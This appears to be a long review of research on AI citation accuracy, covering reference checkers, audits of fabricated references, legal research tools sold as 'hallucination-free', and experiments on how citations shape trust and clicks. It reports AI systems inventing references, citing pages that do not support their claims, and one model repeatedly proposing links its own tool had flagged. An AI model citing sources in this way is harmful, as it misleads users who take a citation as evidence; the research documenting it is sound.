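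|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 1 of 36 (3%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 9 of 27 (33%) |

In the test, 32% of all references were faulty, compared with 3% of those RefChecker passed, so a pass from RefChecker was good evidence that a reference was sound. The references HalRef passed were faulty as often as the whole set, so its passes gave no such evidence. HalRef expects PDFs in one conference's format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The test was also small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document, so another set of papers could change the ranking.

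RefChecker's passes were reliable because it flagged so many references, including half of the good ones. That is tolerable when a third of the references are faulty, but if only one in 100 were, the same error rates would produce about 50 false alarms for every faulty reference caught. Authors and editors would soon ignore the flags, as Herley thought users did with certificate warnings.

Tong and colleagues tested their checker, CiteAnchor, on a much larger set of 3,356 references, 467 of them hallucinated. It caught 378 of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 54 of the 2,889 good ones. Without access to databases or the web, the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also raised 54 false alarms but caught only 120 hallucinated references. Looking references up therefore about tripled the number of errors caught without adding false alarms.

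A commercial checker from GPTZero, a company best known for detecting AI-written text, caught 338 of the 467 bad references but also flagged 47% of the good ones. Tong and colleagues took that figure from the developers of a rival checker and did not rerun the test, so GPTZero's current product may do better.

Headline accuracy figures can hide this problem. CiteTracer caught 97.1% of 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated. Since that set contained no good references, the result gives no information about false alarms. (Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on a mixed set of 2,450 references that they built themselves, where it classified 97.1% correctly.)

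### How often references are invented

Two large audits of scientific papers agree that invented references have multiplied since 2023, but disagree enormously about how many there are.

Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. They took references that carried a digital or PubMed identifier, compared the cited details with the record behind the identifier, and searched for any title that didn't match. According to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part, the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

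Counted by reference, the problem looks far smaller. 4,046 out of 97.1 million is about one in 24,000.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and counted those they couldn't find. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of references that couldn't be found was stable until late 2022, so they treated that share as normal and counted only the excess as hallucinated. They did not try to identify which individual references were fabricated.

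By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (mostly peer-reviewed biomedical papers), 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for 2025, assuming the trend to August continued.

For PubMed Central alone, their estimate for August 2025 is 8,140, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there over three years. Differences in method explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues could not catch invented references that had no identifier. According to Practical Neurology, they also estimated how many of their flags were right but not how many fabrications they missed. Their count is therefore closer to a minimum.

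The figure from Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors have started citing more real works that databases don't cover, although the researchers filtered out non-academic sources. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, warns against attributing such broad estimates to hallucination without careful manual checks. The figure could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that don't exist and left out real titles with invented authors.

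Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many good ones, which makes the invented ones hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals, 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

These counts cover what human authors let through, and AI systems invent references more often. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 for references on 70 orthopaedic recommendations. Of the 2,736 references it produced, 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every detail. The rest apparently cited real works but had at least one error, most often in the PubMed number.

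*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently with newer models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten commercial systems. Between 5% and 18% did not load, depending on the system. They classed a dead link as hallucinated if it had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These made up 3% to 13% of all links. The archive doesn't save every page, so some of these links may have been real.

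The same team gave three newer models a tool that tests links, and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Link testing was the most successful repair in any of these audits, but it only checks that a page loads, and the page may be unrelated to the claim.

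### How a support checker works

A support checker takes a sentence with a citation, fetches the cited source, finds the passages relevant to the sentence's claim, and judges whether they support it. A language model or a smaller model trained for the task usually makes this judgment, and it may also give a confidence score.

Citation checkers often fail to fetch the source, because many publishers charge for access and many websites block automated visitors. A checker that can read only the abstract may miss support that appears in the body of the paper. Finding the right passage is also hard, because programs often search for text that resembles the claim, and a passage saying that magnesium improves sleep uses nearly the same words as one saying that it doesn't.

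Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, also check the sources behind a cited source. If a paper cites a review for a fact, their checker looks at the studies the review cites and judges at each link whether the later paper describes the earlier one faithfully. This can expose a claim that no longer matches its original source. Because the process takes a lot of computation, they train a model that needs less to imitate the results.

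AI citation checkers are weakest at the final step, judging whether the cited page supports the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations and either swapped the case for another or changed only the page number. Fourteen model set-ups caught 93–100% of the swapped cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. The models could tell that a case was about the right subject, but were much worse at judging the specific page. When instructed to check the page, they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

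In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted several kinds of errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were wrong. It averaged 15 steps per excerpt, so this kind of checking takes much more computation than a database lookup.

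### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, audited the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions from a public benchmark and collected 3,474 usable overviews containing 24,060 statements. They then ran HallOumi, a support checker that anyone can download, on each statement and the pages it cited.

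About half of the statements, 12,175, had a citation that the researchers could score. Another 21% were factual claims with no citation. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the scorable statements as supported by a cited page. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi's labels differed from human coders' on 19, and in 16 of those the coders thought the page supported the statement. Correcting for this strictness raises the estimate to 56.7%, but because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%.

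One unsupported answer advised a parent to keep their child awake after the child bumped their head, although none of the cited pages recommended this.

The result also depends on how the researchers handled pages they couldn't open. If a statement cited such a page, they counted the statement as supported when another cited page backed it, and left it out when none did. They left out 2,618 statements this way. Counting them all as unsupported would lower the uncorrected rate from 47% to 39%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56%.

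Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher against checklists written by doctors, and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. This makes sense because the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, which can't be found by checking the statements that are present. A reader who took a tick for support as a sign of a good medical answer would be over-reading it.

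People also cite sources inaccurately. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that reference numbers might be mere "trappings of credibility". The latest estimate of how often such errors occur comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations. It found that 16.9% of citations misreported the source in some way and 8.0% contained a major error, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all.

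A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The studies covered citations from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all the errors predate ChatGPT. The error rate hardly changed over those years, but it varied so much between studies that a new one could reasonably find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

| Population | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
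| Biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 (Topaz and colleagues) | Fabricated reference with an identifier | 0.004% of references |
| Biomedical papers, August 2025 (Zhao and colleagues) | Unfindable title, above the normal rate | 0.27% of references |
| ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedics (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*) | Fabricated reference | 7.1% of references |
| Medical literature, 1984–2022 (Baethge and Jergas) | Source misreported in any way | 16.9% of citations |
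| The same | Major error | 8.0% of citations |
| Google AI Overviews, September 2026 (Agnoli and colleagues) | No cited page backs the statement | about 43% of scorable statements |

The 2.5-fold gap in the table between Google's overviews and doctors' journal articles is not a like-for-like comparison. The overviews answered patients' questions, some of them long and complicated, while the doctors were mostly writing research papers in their own field. A program judged nearly all the overviews, and people judged the journal articles. The definition of a failure also differed, since a journal article could be faulted for getting a number slightly wrong. A fair comparison would need the same judges to apply one definition to both kinds of text on the same topics.

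Fabricated and unsupported citations can be compared more safely within medical journals, though the periods differ. At the rates above, a perfect existence check of 10,000 references would remove at most about 27, and roughly 800 of the rest would still cite a source that doesn't support the claim. AI Overviews cite web pages that Google has found, so nearly all of their citations would presumably pass an existence check too. The orthopaedic results suggest that the check is more useful for a chatbot that writes references from memory.

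### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

As courts began to sanction lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the big legal publishers promoted AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents from the publisher's own database and a language model writes its answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

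*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions included some from the bar exam, some about recent changes in the law, and some that rested on a false assumption. Lawyers and researchers on the team graded the answers by hand. A second grader independently marked a sample of 48, and the two graders agreed on 85% of them.

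An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no citation for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

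The Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law tools all hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database. The rates are per answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, which may account for part of the difference between their rates. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it answered so little.

The vendors' claims and these results can both be true, because they use "hallucination" in different senses. In the narrow sense, a citation is free of hallucination if it leads to a real document, while the broad sense also requires the document to support the answer. In a response printed by Legal Dive, Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, explained that "linked" means a user can open the reference through a hyperlink. A citation that the system can't match to the company's data appears without a link. The link therefore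 shows that a citation passed an existence check, and "hallucination-free" refers to that check. Pfeifer also said that the company's data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, but he gave no figure.

Thomson Reuters was also unclear about what it meant by "hallucination". According to Magesh and colleagues, one of its executives seemed to use the word only for invented cases and laws, while another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Magesh and colleagues point out that, in the narrow sense, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be hallucination-free. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began, which would be hallucinations even in the narrow sense.

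When asked for notable opinions by "Luther A. Wilgarten", a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case, apparently because the case's text often mentioned judges and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. The citation would pass any check that only confirms a case exists. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the Court held, and in another answer it reported a company's claim about itself as the court's ruling.

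Checking whether a cited case still stands did not always prevent wrong answers. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It took the standard from a later case that described it and had not been overturned. The answer was wrong even though the citation to that later case and its symbol for good standing were both accurate.

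Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its answer first and then held back citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, the filter removed the citation that could have revealed the mistake, so a reader who checked every citation in the answer wouldn't find it.

All these tests date from spring 2024, and the products have changed since. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the audit predates the release of Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that in a newer test, legal and general AI systems matched or beat lawyers' accuracy on legal research questions. Many of their citations could still be poor, since a tool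 can give the right answer and cite the wrong case.

One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that "do not stand for the principles" the tools attributed to them. The defender gave the example of an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri that sounded plausible until one read the case. This is one person's experience, and nobody has repeated the Stanford-led audit on the current products.

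*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for an even broader standard, under which a citation counts only if the authority supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. A support checker that compares a sentence with a passage would not check any of these conditions. Some newer promises are about coverage. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's offer to search all 50 states at once and return "comprehensive reports". A lawyer could confirm every citation in such a report and still not know that it had left out a state.

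## Experiments on how citations change trust in AI answers

An unsupported citation does the most harm when it persuades readers to believe a wrong answer. To study this, researchers have added good and bad sources to AI answers and recorded how people respond. In some experiments, citations made people trust the answers slightly more, even when a link was bad. In another, people who could open accurate sources accepted fewer wrong answers, although most people still accepted them.

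### Trust in answers with good and bad citations

Ding and colleagues expected people to trust an answer more simply because they could check it. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online, each of whom typed in ten questions of their own choosing. They passed the questions to ChatGPT, cut the replies to three sentences, and showed them with no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a small number that revealed a web address when the mouse moved over it. For some people the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer, and for others they were picked at random from those that had come up for earlier participants' questions.

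People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that people treat a citation as an endorsement, because five endorsements should raise trust more than one.

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random". After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The paper doesn't test this difference across all the answers, and the ratings varied so much that chance could easily produce it.

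Ding and colleagues analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, but each participant gave about ten. If differences between people accounted for a third of the variation in ratings, the true margins of error would be twice as wide. The effect of relevant citations would then be barely statistically significant, and the difference between relevant and random citations would no longer be significant.

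*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

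References probably raised trust, but only slightly. The measured rise was 0.09 points, about 1.5% of the length of the scale, and it was larger among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. The standard analysis put the chance of such a result at less than one in 1,000 if references had no effect. The chance was 3% when Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups, which accounts for each person having given nine ratings.

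For seven of the nine questions, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and opened an irrelevant page in the other two. Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower than answers with good links, a difference that could be due to chance. The true loss is unlikely to be more than 0.05 points, about half of what the references had added.

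Readers could discover the problem only by opening the one bad link, because the other links in the answer worked. The experiment therefore shows that people gain trust from references they probably haven't opened, but it can't show how they would react if they found a fault.

Google's answers contained some mistakes that the researchers had not introduced. Its answer on how governments fight inflation included ways to fight deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust.

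*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in people's choices between AI answers. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with almost the same increase in preference (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. The citations were not randomly assigned, so answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways. Even so, readers who valued support should have preferred answers with supporting citations by a wider margin.

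### Accurate sources beside wrong answers

Trust ratings don't show whether people end up believing something false. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by asking 308 people to answer factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (they don't).

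Each person answered eight questions. Theta was right on four, but participants didn't know how often it was right. Some of its answers were a single sentence, and others included a paragraph of explanation. Half of the answers came with three clickable sources. The researchers had collected these from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant, and that most of the information in them was accurate. Anyone who opened the sources beside a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of finding the right answer.

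| Form of Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 67% | 78% |
| One sentence with sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Explanation with sources | 80% | 77% |

Adding sources to a one-sentence answer cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant (p=0.002). The paper doesn't report the six-point rise as significant on its own, so the evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they help people accept right ones.

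Explanations counteracted the effect of the sources. The last row of the table is the most realistic, because AI systems normally explain their answers. In that condition, 77% of people accepted a wrong answer, almost the same as the 78% who did when the answer was a single sentence with no explanation or sources.

Participants opened at least one source for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta's answer was wrong and they opened a source, 37% ended up with the right answer, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed and 20% when Theta gave none. So 63% of those who opened an accurate source still gave the wrong answer. They may have missed the relevant figure on a long page, or looked for confirmation and stopped when they thought they had found it. The study didn't record what they read.

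In comments afterwards, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. Another 29 said they had rejected answers that came without sources. In this experiment, missing sources were no reason to doubt an answer, because Theta gave sources as often for wrong answers as for right ones.

Kim and colleagues warn that their result depends on the quality of the sources. They expect that junk or broken links would not protect people from trusting a wrong answer, and think such links could even make it look more trustworthy.

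### Why people who check trust the answer less

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This fits their theory that doubt prompts checking, but at least three other explanations would produce the same pattern:

- The address that appeared looked irrelevant, so the reader lowered the rating.
- Some people are sceptical in general, and they both check more often and give lower ratings.
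- Some questions are hard to answer well, which makes people both curious about the source and less satisfied with the answer.

The analysis can't separate these explanations because it only tested whether low ratings and checking were associated. The order of events doesn't help either, because participants could look at the citations before giving their rating.

"Checking" was also a loose measure, because it only meant moving the mouse over a citation number to reveal an address. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people did this at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. People may be more curious when there are five numbers, but they are also more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

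Bad citations may not destroy trust. Ding and colleagues compared people's trust ratings on the three questions before a citation check with those on the three after it, and found no significant drop, even among people who had seen random addresses. People might have missed the mismatch, or blamed the single answer rather than the chatbot. There were too few checks to settle whether bad citations reduce trust.

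Kim's experiment gives a better clue, because people in it opened real pages and the researchers knew which answers were wrong. Participants rated how well Theta justified each answer, from 1 to 7. People who opened a source gave ratings 0.25 points lower than people who didn't when Theta was right, and 0.79 points lower when it was wrong. If people had opened sources only because they already had doubts, the two gaps should have been about the same, unless wrong answers also looked more doubtful. But people found the wrong answers to these questions more plausible. So some of the difference in ratings probably came from what people read.

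Neither experiment required participants to check sources. A researcher could settle the question by asking a random half of participants to open a source before rating the answer. Any difference in ratings between the halves would then be an effect of checking, because participants' doubts would not determine who checked.

### Answers whose sources nobody could open

After their survey of AI users, Warren and colleagues ran the largest of the four experiments, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In June 2025, each person had to look at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question in it was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or the usual dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

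Half of the versions contained a serious mistake. One told the reader to water the snake plant every day, although it needs the soil to dry out first. Another gave a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high. The chatbot's answer appeared alone or with one of five indicators:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence percentage (85% or 30%)
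- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People rated right answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. The type of indicator, such as a source icon or a confidence label, explained about 0.2% of the variation in these ratings. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between any two indicators, or between any indicator and a plain answer. Trust ratings varied a little more. Source icons and confidence labels both scored higher than percentages, but no indicator differed significantly from a plain answer.

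The level of confidence shown mattered more than the form of the indicator. People who saw an indicator rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. That gap is as large as the one between the ratings of right and wrong answers. The researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator gave no information about whether an answer was right.

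Then the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by about 0.5 if it was right, and the effect of the indicators disappeared. Before that, participants had little except their own knowledge to judge the answer by. They couldn't click on the icons, and nothing they did depended on the answer.

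Li and Aral tested a related signal that is closer to a tick showing that a source supports a statement. They highlighted some statements in green and told participants this meant Google had found content "likely similar to the statement". Orange meant Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. They conclude in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but they did not test answers with only green highlighting. Trust in answers with only orange was 0.34 points lower than in those with both colours. If the two versions were about equally common, nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only answers.

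They showed another group a paragraph on how AI Overviews work, including their strengths and limits. On average, it didn't change trust. But the paragraph was about the system as a whole, and a note about a particular reference might work better.

### How the designs explain the disagreement

The results of the four experiments seem to conflict on whether sources mislead people, help them or have no effect. The experiments differ in what people could do with the sources, which sources came with wrong answers, and what the researchers measured.

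| Study | Access to sources | Sources beside wrong answers | Main measure | Effect of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Address visible under the mouse | Nobody graded the answers | Trust, 1–10 | Relevant ones raised trust by 0.39 |
| Li and Aral | Clickable | Not compared with those beside right answers | Trust, 1–7 | Raised trust by 0.09, about the same with a bad link |
| Kim and colleagues | Clickable | Real and mostly accurate | Agreement with the answer | Up 6 points for right answers, down 10 for wrong ones (one-sentence answers) |
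| Warren and colleagues | None | The same icons as beside right answers | Perceived accuracy and trust, 1–5 | No significant difference from a plain answer |

Differences in what the researchers measured explain a good part of the disagreement, because Kim's experiment contains both results. When Theta gave a wrong answer in one sentence, adding sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. The share who asked a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Yet fewer people accepted the answer. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing. (With an explanation as well, sources left the rating of wrong answers almost unchanged at about 5.5.)

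Trust can also fall without a change in reliance, as *PaperTrail* (2026) found when it tested an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer with evidence from the source. Li and Aral write that trust predicts behaviour, but the link in their data is tiny. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on the page, and trust explained 0.1% of the variation in time spent.

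The quality of the sources matters just as much. Kim's participants could discover Theta's mistakes because the sources were more accurate than the answers. This is most like real cases in which an AI system misreports a good source, as in many of the unsupported statements that auditors found in Google's overviews. If the source contains the same mistake as the answer, opening it would make the answer look correct, but none of the four experiments tested that case.

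The null result from Warren and colleagues is weaker evidence than their sample of 5,151 people suggests, because only about 1,040 of them were in the two groups that test the effect of sources alone, one with source icons and one with no indicator. Groups of about 520 could easily miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and both suggest that merely seeing sources changes opinions only slightly.

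Higher trust can also help. Suppose an AI system is right nine times out of ten, and people respond to its one-sentence answers as Kim's participants did. Adding sources would raise the share of people who end up with the right answer from 63% to 69%. More than four-fifths of that gain would come from people accepting more right answers, and the rest from their rejecting more wrong ones. A worthless citation that made people equally trusting could bring most of that gain, but it would do harm if the system were often wrong.

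All four experiments compared answers that had sources with answers that didn't, but users of current chatbots seldom see both kinds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which told the models to cite their sources, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in about 98% of replies. Citation rates did not track accuracy. When nearly every answer has a citation, a citation is almost no evidence that the answer is right, just as the padlock stopped being useful evidence of a site's honesty once phishing sites had it too.

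### Whether users separate existence from support

A user who understands the difference between an existence check and a support check should trust a reference less if it has passed only the existence check. None of these studies tests that directly, though three come close.

The broken and irrelevant links in Li and Aral's experiment are the nearest match to failed citation checks. A broken link fails an existence check, while an irrelevant page passes that check but fails a support check. Participants reacted to neither, but the result for irrelevant pages rests on only two questions and is very imprecise. The true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.14 points to a rise of 0.12, and a fall that large would more than cancel the trust that references had added. The broken and irrelevant links also appeared in different questions, so a direct comparison would mix the effect of link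 type with that of topic.

Ding's random citations were real pages unrelated to the answer, so they too would pass an existence check and fail a support check. The relevant citations were search results for text that ChatGPT had already written, and nobody checked whether they supported it, so the experiment compared related pages with unrelated ones. *Search Arena* did sort citations by whether they supported the claim, and its users didn't seem to care whether they did.

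The evidence in all three cases is people's ratings or choices, which don't show what they thought a citation meant. People might react similarly to good and bad citations because they believe a real source must support the claim, because they know it might not but didn't check, or because they checked and misjudged the source.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them about it. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This belief is about how the system produced the answer, which neither an existence check nor a support check tests. The belief would have been wrong in the main experiment, where ChatGPT wrote the explanations and Perplexity supplied the sources separately.

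People who work with sources for a living may make this distinction more easily. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers searching for information with AI systems of their choice. They describe two separate obstacles: the systems didn't make clear which sources they had used, and the answers weren't faithful to the sources.

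A direct test would show everyone the same answers and references and vary only the label: none, "verified", "source found" or "source supports this claim". Participants would estimate how many of 100 references with that label support their claims, then decide whether to use the answer. If estimates were the same for "source found" and "source supports this claim", people would be treating a source's existence as support for the claim. If the estimates differed but people used the answers equally often, that would mean they understood the labels but did not act on them.

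## Usage data: how often people open the sources an AI cites

In Kim's experiment, participants opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. In everyday searching, the rate is closer to 1%. Taking the citation as proof is only one of several reasons people leave a source closed.

### Clicks from Google's AI summaries

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analysed the web addresses 900 US adults visited in March 2025, as recorded by an app they had installed. In April the researchers reran all 68,879 of the participants' Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary. The researchers then looked at what each person had done after searching. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the published figures.

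| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to a site not listed on the page | 65% | 69% |

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, and some summaries may have changed between March and April. Any clicks they missed are probably in the last row or among the ordinary results. They could also have overcounted, because they credited a click to the summary if the link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. Phones may hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". Even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be low.

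Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using a model that controlled for the wording of the search and for differences between people. For a short search, the odds of clicking an ordinary result were still about 45% lower when a summary appeared. They say they can't tell from their data whether the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and questions, which may be easier to answer without leaving the page.

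### Reasons people do click

Click rates on citations were low before AI answers existed. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in only 0.29% of page views, and 93% of the cited links received no clicks. They held the mouse over a footnote for more than a second in 1.4% of page views.

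Readers clicked on references more often in short articles (0.68%) than in comparable long ones (0.27%). When an article grew between October 2018 and April 2019, its click rate tended to fall. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that readers turn to the references when the article hasn't told them what they wanted to know. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular, which suggests curiosity more than doubt, so a click doesn't necessarily mean that the reader was checking a claim.

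The pattern was different on Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, which answers scientific questions with reports that cite papers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) found that users clicked through to a paper from 5.5% of the reports a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% of those it rated as low quality. Asta's users are often looking for papers, so a good report gives them something worth opening. A rise in clicks could therefore mean that answers had become worse, as on Wikipedia, or better, as on Asta.

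Asta's users also opened evidence more often as they made more queries. Clicking a citation in a report opens a card with the excerpt meant to support the claim. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues think users were discovering that they could verify claims this way, but some of the rise may have occurred because users who clicked more were more likely to come back.

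### Students judging nine AI systems

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* reports a study in which 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems to answer questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers asked them to judge the accuracy of each answer but gave no instructions about references. Students hovered over and clicked references most often in ChatGPT, about 22% and 12% of the time respectively. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems whose references were poor.

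The paper's text doesn't specify whether the rates are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking 12% of references would mean opening about one per answer, which is fairly careful. If the 12% refers to answers, people looked at the sources in only about one answer in eight.

The paper suggests a possible "trust gap", in which users accept answers without validating them. But the students may already have known why leaves change colour, and they lost nothing by being wrong. They could also have been satisfied with an answer without believing that its sources supported it. Because the study covered 12 students and the systems of July 2025, it is better evidence that people can be satisfied without checking than of how often this happens.

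### How the layout and the task change the count

How often people look at sources also depends on how the system displays them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed topic, such as universal health care, with help from a chatbot. One group saw no sources, and the other four saw them in different layouts. People moved the mouse over the sources about 25 times each when the details were always visible, but four or five times when they had to open a list or hover over a number.

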